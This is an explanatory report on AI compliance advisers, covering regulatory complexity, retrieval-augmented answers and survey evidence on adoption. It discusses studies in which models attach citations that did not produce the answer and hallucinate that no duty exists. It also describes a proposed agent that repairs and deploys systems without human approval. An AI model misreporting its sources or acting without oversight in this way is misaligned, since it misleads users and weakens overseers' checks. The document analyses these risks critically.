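# Delegating regulatory compliance to AI systems

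## What does an AI compliance adviser do?

An AI compliance adviser is an AI system that tells a regulated party what a rule requires or how to meet it. A regulated party is a person or organisation on whom a rule places a duty. Compliance means finding out what the rules require, doing it, and being able to show afterwards that it was done. A regulated party unsure of its duties could always read the rules, pay a lawyer or risk breaking them, and it can now also ask an AI compliance adviser.

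Some AI compliance advisers are specialised products. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) describes two that deal with data privacy. Transcend sells tools that research the applicable statutes and compare them with a company's own requirements, while DataGrail's software drafts a privacy impact assessment for a person to approve. A general chatbot does the same job when someone asks it a legal question. DataGrail's co-founder, Daniel Barber, told the outlet that companies short of resources end up taking on legal risk. His company sells software to reduce that risk, but his point is hard to dismiss for small firms, because those that don't use software may have nobody reading the rules.

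### Five steps and one firm

An AI compliance adviser works in five steps: it finds the relevant rules, interprets them, applies them to the facts, acts, and keeps evidence. An invented example will illustrate each step. A furniture maker in Denver employs 40 people, one of whom works from Chicago. It has bought software that ranks job applicants, and its office manager asks an AI compliance adviser what the firm must do.

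An AI compliance adviser has to find the rules that apply to a firm, and it can easily rely on outdated ones. Colorado enacted a law on AI in hiring and similar decisions in 2024, postponed it, and then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The 2024 act exempted some firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees from its duties on risk management, impact assessments and website notices, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The exemption had conditions, including that the firm did not train the AI on its own data, according to HR Dive. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions from 1 January 2027 and has no exemption by headcount. An adviser drawing on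 a 2024 article could therefore point a 40-person firm to an exemption that no longer exists. The employee in Chicago could also bring the firm under Illinois's duties on AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026 and generally apply to any employer with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

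Interpreting a law can depend on a single phrase. The Colorado duties apply when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. New York City's law on hiring tools has a narrower test. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) explains that the employer must rely on the output alone, weigh it above every other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. A ranking that counts exactly as much as an interview could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not New York City's. *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (Moore & Van Allen, 2026) reported in late November that Colorado had adopted its implementing rules, but that they were not yet final and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay or prevent enforcement. A good answer to the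 office manager would have to include that uncertainty.

The adviser also needs facts about what the company does, and some of these may not be written down. Suppose the hiring manager interviews mainly the applicants at the top of the list. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) discusses almost this case and concludes that the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome even though a human chose the hire. But no document records the manager's habit. *Speed without certainty* (2025), written by two partners at the law firm Ashurst for Financier Worldwide, describes a real failure of this sort. A gaming operator wanted to know what kept under-age patrons out. Its register of obligations, which a vendor had prepared with AI assistance, mentioned electronic ID scanners and biometric gates. The actual control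 was the bouncers at every entrance, and the software had no data about them.

In Colorado, acting means telling applicants about the tool before using it, sending a plain-language explanation within 30 days of a rejection that the tool materially influenced, and offering a human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable". Evidence means keeping records for at least three years, but records may not be enough. Under the draft rules of August 2026, a firm that could not explain how the tool influenced a decision would not comply, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), though the adopted text may differ. The furniture maker did not build the ranking software and may not know how it influenced a decision.

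### Four kinds of tool

Vendors call quite different products "AI". The important differences for the firm are how much each product decides and how much of that decision a user can inspect.

| Kind of tool | What it decides | What a user can inspect | In the invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule software | Whether the facts meet a condition that a person wrote | The rule itself | Warns that a 30-day deadline is near |
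| Statistical monitoring | Which records deserve attention | The flagged records and perhaps a score, but seldom a reason | Flags a cluster of rejections among older applicants |
| Language-model adviser | What a rule means for this firm | The answer, its stated reasons and its citations | Lists the notices that the firm must send |
| Agent | What to do, and then does it | Logs and altered documents, often after the event | Rewrites the application page and publishes it |

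Fixed-rule software can be wrong, but anyone can read the error in its rules, such as 60 days typed instead of 30. The drawback is that people have to write and update every rule. Statistical monitoring looks for patterns in a firm's data. The Ashurst partners are sceptical of AI as an interpreter of law, but they see value in this use, for example in comparing customer complaints with an accurate list of obligations to find misconduct early.

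A language-model adviser takes over interpreting regulations, and an agent also takes over acting on them. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives the clearest blueprint for an agent, intended for developers that must keep an AI system within AI law. One component, the Inspector, diagnoses breaches. A second, the Mechanic, repairs them by editing data, code or documentation, then calls the Inspector again, repeating the process until the Inspector finds the system compliant. Marino and Lane want the repaired system to go live automatically, because waiting for a person would reduce the speed that justifies the design.

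The paper treats a false finding of compliance as an especially serious error and warns that missing facts can cause it. Yet in its design, the Inspector need not output anything when it finds compliance. The user would therefore have the least to inspect when a mistake does the most harm, a problem that deserves more attention than the paper gives it.

### From question to cited answer

A language-model adviser often works by retrieval, in which software looks up passages of law or guidance and gives them to the model before it answers. Information can be lost at every stage.

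An AI compliance adviser starts with the user's question, which may leave out relevant facts. Suppose an office manager writes that the company has 40 people in Denver and uses software to rank job applicants, then asks what the company has to do. The manager doesn't mention that one employee works in Chicago, or that the company usually interviews from the top of the ranked list. A good lawyer would ask where the employees work and how the company uses the rankings.

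Next, the system searches statutes, guidance and articles, which it stores as short passages. It scores each passage by how well it matches the question, either in shared words or in similar meaning. This method works poorly on statutes, because they spread one duty over several places. The section of the Colorado act that requires notice uses the words "deployer" and "consumer" and never mentions employers or job applicants. The definition that makes a job applicant a consumer is in a different section. A search on the office manager's words could easily find the definition and miss the duty. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) reports the same difficulty in tests. Most search methods scored about as high as the test allowed on questions from American health-privacy rules with a flat structure, but simple matching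 was not enough for regulations full of cross-references.

Only the best-matching passages reach the language model. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave their models five passages of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), though commercial systems may allow much more. The remaining passages don't affect the answer unless the model learned their content in training. The passages it does receive may lack their date or heading, and a paragraph of the repealed 2024 act reads much like a paragraph of the law in force.

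The model then generates the answer, token by token, from the question, the passages and the patterns it learned in training. At this step it can hallucinate, which means it makes a plausible statement that its sources do not support. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a user asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised no funds. It should have answered that the documents did not settle the question. In compliance, the same error means telling a user that they have no duty when the retrieved passages simply don't mention one.

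In one study, the main benefit of retrieval was that a reader could trace an answer back to a provision. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on regulatory questions with and without retrieved passages. Without the passages, the models wrote plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Yet one model's automatic quality score was only slightly higher with the passages (0.668) than without them (0.657), partly because a vague answer contains little for a source to contradict. How often such advice is right is a separate question, and harder to measure.

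That benefit depends on the citations, and readers can easily assume they show more than they do. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. Some systems write the answer first and look for a supporting document afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful. Even a model that cites as it writes may produce the answer from its training and attach whichever passage looks similar. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

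Khan and Bhuyan tested whether planting words from a model's answer in an unrelated document would change its citation. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the Ledger article was still there. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation switched to the document with the planted words in 9 to 15 per cent of cases. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it did so in about 3 per cent.

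Wallat and colleagues, using a much larger model, had put the share of unfaithful citations at up to 57 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan object that the earlier experiment had no control run to show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway, so the figure may be too high. Both experiments used general-knowledge questions, and both measured how easily a few matching words can shift a citation to another passage, rather than how often citations mislead when no passage has been altered. There is still a sign of the problem in regulatory work, where *Citation-Closure Retrieval* found that, without a structure tying each claim to its rule, models treated citations as "post-hoc footers" even when the search had found the right evidence.

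A written justification, like a citation, is generated text that does not necessarily show how the system produced the answer. This may not matter much for the office manager's immediate purpose, because if the statute does set a 30-day limit, the limit binds the firm however the system arrived at it. But an unfaithful citation misleads her about the system's method, and therefore about how far to rely on its next answer.

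### Understanding, verifying and trusting

The office manager could come away with three different things, and vendors' talk of "transparency" tends to blur them.

She might understand the rule well enough to explain why a ranking counts as a material influence, and to work out for herself whether the answer would change if the firm interviewed every applicant. She might instead be able to verify the answer by checking it against a source independent of the system that gave it. For example, she can open the act on the legislature's website and find the 30 days without understanding much else about the law. Or she might have grounds to trust the adviser, such as a record of correct answers to similar questions or a vendor willing to stand behind the output. Most clients of accountants have only grounds for trust, and many do fine.

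Some answers are much easier to verify than others. She can check "You must send a notice" by reading the relevant provision, but to check "No other law applies to you" she would have to redo the search by other means. The false reassurance about Illinois would be an answer of the second kind.

There can also be less reason to trust a platform than its vendor suggests. The Ashurst partners describe a multinational considering a platform whose vendor promised to write all the company's obligations, map all its controls and keep both up to date. When questioned, the developers conceded they could guarantee speed but not accuracy, and the vendor declined to underwrite the output.

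Delegation means letting a system's recommendation settle what the organisation does, whether or not a person formally approves it. Suppose the adviser drafts the notice to applicants and a memo concluding that only Colorado law applies. The office manager corrects the spelling of the firm's name and clicks "approve". She had the right to refuse, but she had no second source and no reason to think of Illinois. She would have approved a memo with the opposite conclusion, so the software made the decision. More time and training would help, but even a well-prepared reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong.

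Colorado's legislators faced the same problem in hiring itself. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that a firm does not escape the act just because a human reviews each output. If a rejected applicant asks for "meaningful human review", the act requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output's limitations and main factors, and "not default to the system output". These requirements protect the applicant, but the act sets no such standard for the person who approves the firm's compliance memo, and the office manager would not meet most of the requirements.

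## Has regulation become more complex?

Researchers and lobbyists have counted the words in American, German and EU law and found that all three have grown substantially. It is harder to tell whether they have also become more complex. Regulatory complexity is how hard a body of rules is to understand and apply, which differs from its length. The office manager in Denver could have overlooked Illinois's law, or the end of Colorado's exemption for small firms, even if each law had been a single page long.

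### Five things that people call complexity

People who complain about complex regulation may mean the volume of text, the number of distinct requirements, the cross-references between provisions, the rate at which rules change, or the overlap between jurisdictions. These have quite different effects on how advice is checked.

Volume is the easiest aspect of complexity to measure and probably matters least. The office manager can look up a cited 30-day limit whether the rest of the act runs to 20 pages or 2,000. Volume becomes a problem when the adviser lists everything the firm must do, because she would have to read the whole act to know that the list was complete. A larger number of distinct requirements has a similar effect, since the adviser could leave out any of them.

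Cross-references make even a single cited answer hard to check, because the cited provision may depend on a definition elsewhere, as Colorado's notice duty does. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) note in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* that readers of fragmented laws more often have to combine information from several places, and that this is harder because few legal databases can display a chosen set of provisions together.

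Change is worse, because it can make the source used for checking wrong too. If the office manager compares the adviser's answer with an outdated article, the article may contain the same mistake even though it is independent of the adviser. When jurisdictions overlap, everything she reads may be correct and current, but she won't learn from the Colorado act that she also needs to check Illinois law. Change and overlap therefore make advice harder to check than the other properties do, and they are the two that researchers have measured least.

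### How much law has grown

Katz and colleagues took yearly snapshots of all federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. They turned each snapshot into a network whose nodes are parts of statutes, such as chapters, sections and paragraphs, and whose links show which parts contain or refer to others.

| Federal statutes | US 1994 | US 2018 | Change | Germany 1994 | Germany 2018 | Change |
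|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.0m | 21.2m | +51% | 4.5m | 7.4m | +64% |
| Structural elements | 452,400 | 828,100 | +83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | +34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | +53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | +81% |

American drafters mostly added subdivisions, and German drafters mostly added cross-references. Katz and colleagues think these are substitute ways of fitting new content into old law, and they read both as signs of growing complexity. The American figures support that reading less well than the German ones. Dividing references by words gives about 4.1 cross-references per thousand words of American statute in 1994 and 4.2 in 2018, so the average page had hardly more cross-references than before, though there were far more pages. In Germany the rate rose from about 17 to 19 per thousand words.

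Much of the new law also has little to do with firms. Katz and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to the expansion of the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. But financial regulation was among the fastest-growing topics in both countries, so banks have stronger grounds than furniture makers for objecting to the growth.

Firms must follow both statutes and the regulations that government agencies issue under them. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) covers both for the years 1998 to 2019. It found that regulations increasingly dominate American federal law, while statutes still dominate in Germany. Counting only statutes therefore misses a growing share of American federal law.

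Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025) extended the American series back almost a hundred years in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*. They took scanned editions of the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, used a language model to repair the garbled text, and joined the result to the digital editions that begin in 1994. To test the repair, they put scans of the 1994 and 2000 editions through the same process and compared the results with the official digital versions. The word counts for each title (a broad subject division of the Code) matched almost perfectly. They excluded the first edition, from 1926, because it still contained too many errors.

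From 1934 to 2023 the Code grew steadily, and references between its titles became denser. Its word count is an imperfect measure of the length of the law, because on average about 54 per cent of a title's words are headers, historical notes and records of revisions. An amendment can add a note without making the law itself longer.

The number of different words in a title rose roughly with the square root of its total word count (the average exponent was 0.47), so when a title doubled in length, its vocabulary grew by only about 39 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that a code twice as long contains twice as many ideas. It is not a sign of restraint by lawmakers, because newspapers and web pages follow much the same pattern.

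The steepest growth figure is for the EU. It comes from SMVdanmark, an association of small and medium-sized Danish businesses that campaigns for less burdensome EU law. For *Reguleringsbyrden fra EU vokser ufortrødent* (roughly, "The regulatory burden from the EU keeps growing", 2025), SMVdanmark counted the words in all EU regulations and directives in force, using a database drawn partly from the EU's official legal website. The total rose from about 5.6 million words in 2000 to 22.9 million on 13 October 2025.

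SMVdanmark also claims that the total has grown at record speed since 2022, which depends on how one measures speed. The EU has added nearly 0.8 million words a year since then, compared with an average of under 0.7 million before, but percentage growth has slowed from about 6 per cent a year to under 4. The association's figure for total growth since 2022 is also wrong. It gives 15.9 per cent in one place and 15.8 in another, but a rise from 20.0 to 22.9 million words is 14.5 per cent. These errors don't affect the long-run fourfold increase. A larger problem is that an EU regulation can replace separate national rules, and a count of EU law alone would record the replacement only as growth.

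These counts all measure change, but they overlap little. Katz and colleagues measured net growth from year to year, in which additions and deletions cancel out, so they expect the real amount of legislative activity to be much higher. Both American series cover only federal law. They exclude the Colorado, Illinois and New York City rules that might apply to the furniture maker, and Katz and colleagues leave open whether state law is growing faster than federal law.

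### A measure that separates rules from words

*Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (Colliard and Georg, 2023) is the most careful attempt to measure complexity separately from length. It treats a regulation as an algorithm, a list of instructions that takes in facts about a regulated party and returns an action, such as a fine or a higher capital requirement.

Formally, a regulatory problem is a mapping φ from a set of regulated entities X to a set of actions A. It represents what the regulator wants to happen to each entity. The regulation F is the sequence of words that someone writes to achieve this, and f is what those words mean when read perfectly. A real reader may understand something slightly different, which Colliard and Georg write as f̃, and the action finally taken towards an entity x is f̂(x). Mistakes can enter at each stage, and this gives three dimensions of complexity:

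- **Problem complexity** is the probability that the drafter writes a text whose correct meaning f differs from the intended φ. It rises with the number of different things a regulation tries to do, whatever the wording.
- **Psychological complexity** is the probability that a reader misunderstands the text, so that f̃ ≠ f.
- **Computational complexity** is the probability that someone applying the text to a particular entity gets the wrong result, so that f̂(x) ≠ f(x).

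Each dimension can also be measured by the effort needed instead of the chance of error. All of them depend on who is reading, so the same act can be more complex for an office manager than for an employment lawyer. Computational complexity also depends on the regulated party. A long banking law that exempts small banks from most of its rules may be hard to read but easy to apply to a small bank.

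Nobody knows these probabilities until people have used a regulation, so Colliard and Georg looked for features of the text that could predict them. They adapted a method for measuring computer programs that Maurice Halstead published in 1977. The method sorts the contents of a text into operands, which are the things and values a rule is about, and operators, which do something with them. Operators can be logical ("if", "and"), mathematical ("equals", "above") or regulatory (imposing a requirement).

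One of their examples comes from Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital. It gives a risk weight of 20 per cent to claims on banks incorporated in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The risk weight is the share of an asset's value that counts when a bank works out how much capital it needs. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, a €100 loan to an OECD bank counts as €20 and requires €1.60 of capital.

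Written as code, the rule is: if the asset class equals "claims", and the issuer equals "bank", and the issuer's country equals "OECD", then the risk weight is 0.2. It has eight operands, consisting of four labels (asset class, issuer, issuer's country and risk weight) and their four values. It also has four logical operators (if, and, and, then), three mathematical operators (the three tests of equality) and one regulatory operator, which assigns the weight. As a hypothetical example, suppose the drafter adds a second rule in the same form that gives a weight of 100 per cent to claims on banks outside the OECD.

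| Measure | What it counts | One rule | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | All operands and operators | 16 | 32 |
| Cyclomatic | Logical operators | 4 | 8 |
| Quantity | Regulatory operators, or roughly the number of rules | 1 | 2 |
| Potential | Different operands, plus two | 10 | 12 |
| Diversity | Different operators | 5 | 5 |
| Level | Potential divided by length | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Potential is the size of the shortest program that could do the same task. That program would have to name every input and output, but it would need only two operators, a ready-made function and an assignment. Adding the second rule doubles the length and the number of rules but introduces only two new operands, "outside the OECD" and the new weight. A wordier draft of the first rule would be longer without adding a rule or a concept.

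To find out which measures of complexity predict difficulty, Colliard and Georg generated 38 artificial regulations in the style of Basel I and gave them to finance students who had taken a course on the subject. They analysed the answers of 118 students, who each received nine regulations at random and used them to calculate a bank's risk-weighted assets from a balance sheet. On average, the students got 68.6 per cent right. Among regulations of equal length, one extra rule (the average was 4.79) cut the chance of a correct answer to 53.8 per cent. One extra operand raised the average time for a correct answer from 132 to 145 seconds. After accounting for the number of rules, they found no detectable relation between length and mistakes.

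This is good evidence about distinct requirements, but it covers little of what else makes compliance difficult. The students had every rule and fact on one screen, so they didn't have to find out which law applied, follow a reference into another statute or notice a repeal. The measures also exclude cross-references by design. When Colliard and Georg classified the vocabulary of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, they set aside 2,450 legal references as neither operands nor operators.

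### What complexity costs

According to HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren’t Necessarily More Complex* (2026), Colliard and Georg later compared their measures with the results of a European Banking Authority (EBA) survey that asked banks which rules cost them most. The number of rules accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in cost, while length accounted for almost none.

The 89 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The article does not give the number of banks or regulations, or make clear whether the figure is a share of all the variation or only of the part that the measures could explain. The cost data are also probably banks' opinions. In the questionnaire for its *Cost of compliance study* (2020), the EBA asked banks to assess the cost of particular reporting requirements, and its *Study of the cost of compliance with supervisory reporting requirement* ranked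 the reporting forms by the share of banks that rated their cost high or medium-high. If Colliard and Georg used these answers, as seems likely, their result explains which forms banks find burdensome, not how many euros each form costs. Still, the survey result is consistent with the experiment, in which the researchers controlled the rules, and that makes the main finding believable.

HEC Paris cites an EBA estimate that supervisory reporting costs European banks €19.6 billion, or roughly 5 per cent of their operating expenses. Banks said the main cause was the difficulty of understanding the requirements. Large and medium-sized banks were more sensitive to the number of rules, and small banks to the range of concepts. Colliard and Georg suggest that small banks are exempt from many reporting duties but still have to understand what the rules mean. The same would apply to a 40-person furniture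 maker, which has to understand an exemption before it can use it.

Evidence for small firms outside banking is thinner. SMVdanmark claims that compliance often costs small and medium-sized firms more than 10 per cent of their profits, but it cites no source for the figure.

### Does simplification help?

Shortening the text is unlikely to help much if the duties stay the same. Colliard and Georg think that a policymaker who cut length but kept the content "would presumably completely miss" the goal of simplifying. Counting acts can also be misleading. In Katz and colleagues' data, the number of German federal acts longer than about a paragraph rose from around 1,550 in 1994 to over 1,800 in 2005. The government then deliberately cut the number back to around 1,550 by 2011, and it was around 1,600 in 2018. The number of words grew by 64 per cent over the whole period, even though the number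 of acts barely changed.

New Financial is a think tank supported by the financial industry that favours larger European capital markets. Its *Measuring the volume of EU financial regulation* argues that the volume of rules imposes real costs, but concedes that scale alone does not equal complexity.

Complexity is not always a waste. Colliard and Georg acknowledge that more detailed rules can match requirements more closely to risks. In a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Giannetti (2026) considers it an open question in theory whether regulatory complexity does more harm than good. One possible harm she describes is that politicians who want to look decisive after a financial crisis add poorly designed rules to the existing ones.

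Amendments meant to simplify regulation can also add rules. The EU's AI omnibus, a set of amendments to its AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The postponement gives firms time to prepare, which may be very valuable to them, but it leaves the number of rules, as Colliard and Georg count them, unchanged, and the bans increase it.

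An amendment can also make compliance harder for a time, even when the final rules are simpler. During the transition, a firm has to know the old rule, the new rule and the date of the change. Coupette and colleagues warn that even the official consolidated text of American federal law may lag several years behind the law itself. The network studies use snapshots of the law, which can't measure this transitional burden, so its size is unknown. One example of how it arises is Colorado's postponement and replacement of its AI act.

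The effect should fade once the new rules have settled, provided that lawmakers don't keep changing them. That may not happen in the EU, where SMVdanmark finds that most new regulation extends existing acts. *The Simplification of EU Financial Regulation* (2025), a report for a meeting of EU finance ministers, proposes simplifying both existing and future rules. Doing so in one large reform would put firms through a single transition, while yearly amendments could keep them in transition permanently, even if each round removed some rules.

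## Does complexity lead organisations to rely on AI advisers?

The claim to test is that firms facing more complex rules delegate more of their compliance decisions to AI, other things equal. A test needs to account for differences in software and staff skills, because a bank faces more complex rules than a bakery but also has more software and more staff who know how to use it. It also needs to distinguish delegating a decision to AI from using a chatbot to summarise a statute and then asking a lawyer what to do.

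Marino and Lane argue that automated compliance is inevitable for developers of AI systems. They consider human-led methods "destined to fail" because AI systems are becoming too large and changeable for people to keep compliant in a reasonable time. They cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. But much of their argument rests on the complexity of the AI systems rather than the rules, so it applies poorly to a company that doesn't develop AI, such as a furniture maker.

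### Why complexity might increase delegation

Finding out whether a law applies costs roughly the same for a firm of 40 people as for one of 4,000, so it costs the small firm about a hundred times more per employee. Many small firms don't pay it. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, surveyed over 10,000 small businesses and found that only a quarter used professional help with legal issues, while around half handled them alone or did nothing. For that half, an AI compliance adviser would replace guesswork rather than a lawyer. The figures show an unmet need for advice, but not that firms turn to AI to meet it.

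Rules can also change faster than staff can read them, and a firm operating in several jurisdictions must follow the changes in each. KPMG's *CCO Insight*, a summary of a discussion among chief compliance officers, recommends AI tools for tracking them. James Sturrock of the software company Nutanix told Tech Monitor that only something like agentic AI could keep data compliant when it is spread across many services and countries. KPMG sells advice and Nutanix sells AI software, so both have an interest in this argument. Sturrock also expects the agent to refer decisions to a person, so he is describing assistance rather than delegation.

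The closest causal evidence concerns older technology. *Regtech*, an article in the Journal of Financial Economics, examined how American broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or themselves) responded to new requirements for internal controls. The accompanying *RegTech slides* report that the firms bought servers, computers and data-management software to comply. Collier's *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, written for the McCombs School of Business in Texas, reports that affected firms spent 24 per cent more on information technology. At smaller firms, budgets rose by 30 per cent and profits fell by 24 per cent.

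This is good evidence that regulation can make firms buy technology. But the software managed records and did not interpret the rules, and new requirements are not necessarily more complex. The technology was also a large fixed cost, unlike a chatbot subscription, so small firms might take up AI advice more readily than they took up the earlier systems.

### Why complexity might discourage it

Complex rules make human advice more expensive, but they also make it riskier to replace that advice with AI. Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 to answer a question, an AI compliance adviser costs almost nothing, and a wrong answer leads to a $100,000 penalty. If the AI's chance of error is 2 percentage points higher than the lawyer's, delegating to the AI saves $3,000 and adds $2,000 in expected penalties, so the firm gains. If more complex rules raise the lawyer's fee to $6,000 and widen the gap in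 error rates to 8 points, delegating saves $6,000 but adds $8,000 in expected penalties, so the firm does better with the lawyer.

If the gap had widened to only 4 points, delegating would still have been worthwhile. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether complexity increases or reduces delegation, and the effect may differ between firms. A firm that can't afford $6,000 will compare the AI with its own guess, so complexity could make small firms more likely to delegate and large firms less likely.

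This calculation assumes that the firm knows the error rates. Complex answers are also harder to check, which should make a careful firm more reluctant to delegate. Some firms seem cautious. *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain* (Hodge, 2026) reports that organisations are spending more on AI for compliance while many still doubt its accuracy. Steve Morgan of Pegasystems, which sells automation software to banks, told Tech Monitor that generative AI was not predictable or accurate enough for banks' compliance work unless the model had been trained for the specific task.

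Complexity could also lead firms to use AI more to find and summarise rules but less to decide what to do. A survey that only measured whether firms used AI for compliance would show the increase but not the decrease.

### Other reasons to adopt AI

Firms may be automating compliance to save money, however complex the rules are. Bloomberg Government cites both a "widening web" of obligations and tightening budgets as reasons for automating privacy compliance. Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, told the outlet that resources for privacy had not kept up with the volume and speed of business. A company that launches twice as many products needs twice as many reviews, even if no law has changed.

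Pressure to adopt AI can also come from senior management, as *Compliance officers grapple with AI risks as upper management pushes adoption* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes. Executives who see competitors adopting AI may want it too. Vendors also have an incentive to tell customers that regulation is overwhelming. If a compliance officer then cites complexity as the reason for a purchase, it is hard to know whether complexity led to the purchase or the officer is repeating the vendor's sales pitch.

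Some firms would probably have adopted AI regardless of complexity. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examined when public companies first adopted OpenAI's product for large organisations. Companies were more likely to adopt it if they already had more research, software or accumulated administrative and sales spending per employee. When the researchers left out technology and research-heavy companies, only the link with research remained statistically significant. A study of complexity would therefore have to account for firms' earlier investments. This comparison controls for industry, so it can't show whether heavily regulated industries adopt more AI.

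Causation may also run the other way. Using AI creates compliance work, so a firm that uses a lot of AI may have heavy compliance worries because of it. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reports an industry survey in which 85 per cent of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points from 2025.

### What the surveys measure

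Most of the available surveys cover financial firms. For Britain, the baseline is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank and its fellow regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 118 firms surveyed, 75 per cent used AI, and nearly half of those that did had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The two regulators closed a new survey on 31 July 2026 and expected to publish the results by the end of the year (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*).

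The most useful independent source is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Three companies that sell compliance services or software have also published surveys, but they have an interest in the results. ACA Group published *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) with a professional association, CUBE published *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026), and MCO published a survey that The Harris Poll ran for it.

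| Survey | Sample | Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 financial firms, October 2025 to January 2026 | How far has the firm adopted AI for regulatory compliance? | 138 firms at least piloting it, about 46% of those that answered | Experiments and working systems together |
| ACA Group | 261 of its clients and the association's members, September 2026 | Does the firm use AI for any compliance activity? | 43% do | Mostly assistance |
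| MCO | 370 senior compliance staff at financial firms with at least 500 employees, published October 2026 | Does the compliance programme use AI in some way? | 100% do | Any use at all |
| CUBE | Over 2,000 senior practitioners in 11 countries, published November 2026 | How advanced is AI in core processes, and may it act autonomously in compliance and risk work? | 59% call it embedded or advanced; 10% let it act autonomously | Assistance, and some delegation |

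(The 46 per cent is an estimate from the counts and percentages that the Cambridge researchers give for two groups of firms.)

The gap between 43 and 100 per cent is probably due to the phrase "in some way", which can include almost anything, and to firm size. ACA Group's respondents most commonly worked at firms with 11 to 50 employees, while MCO's worked at much larger ones. If fixed costs were the main reason for adopting AI, small firms should use it more than large ones. In these two surveys the larger firms reported more use, but the samples differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

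CUBE's figure of 10 per cent is the closest measure of delegation, but it could be too low. A firm whose managers approve every AI recommendation without checking it might truthfully answer that its AI doesn't act autonomously. In the same survey, 57 per cent of respondents did not yet trust AI outputs for critical decisions.

The Cambridge results fit the rival explanations at least as well as they fit complexity. Among firms that were already scaling AI or transforming their business with it, 63 per cent had adopted it for regulatory compliance, compared with 34 per cent of the others. Across all firms, 79 per cent used AI for process automation, far more than used it for compliance. The researchers conclude that firms have invested most where the business case is established and "the consequences of failure are bounded". One would expect this pattern if difficult rules discouraged delegation.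 But participation was voluntary, so keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply, and the researchers warn against inferring causes from a survey taken at a single time.

Timing is another reason to doubt that complexity explains most of the recent growth in AI use. In ACA Group's surveys, the share of firms formally using AI for any purpose rose from 45 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2026. American law did not become nearly twice as complex in those two years by any of the measures described earlier, but AI systems improved greatly. Complexity might still explain which firms adopted AI first, or what they used it for.

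CUBE reports that 17 per cent of firms now track more than 100 regulatory developments a month, up from 2 per cent in 2025. Regulatory activity is very unlikely to have grown that much in a year. More likely, software has made it easier to track more developments, or the sample changed. If software explains the rise, AI would have increased the amount of regulation that firms notice.

### Meta's risk assessments

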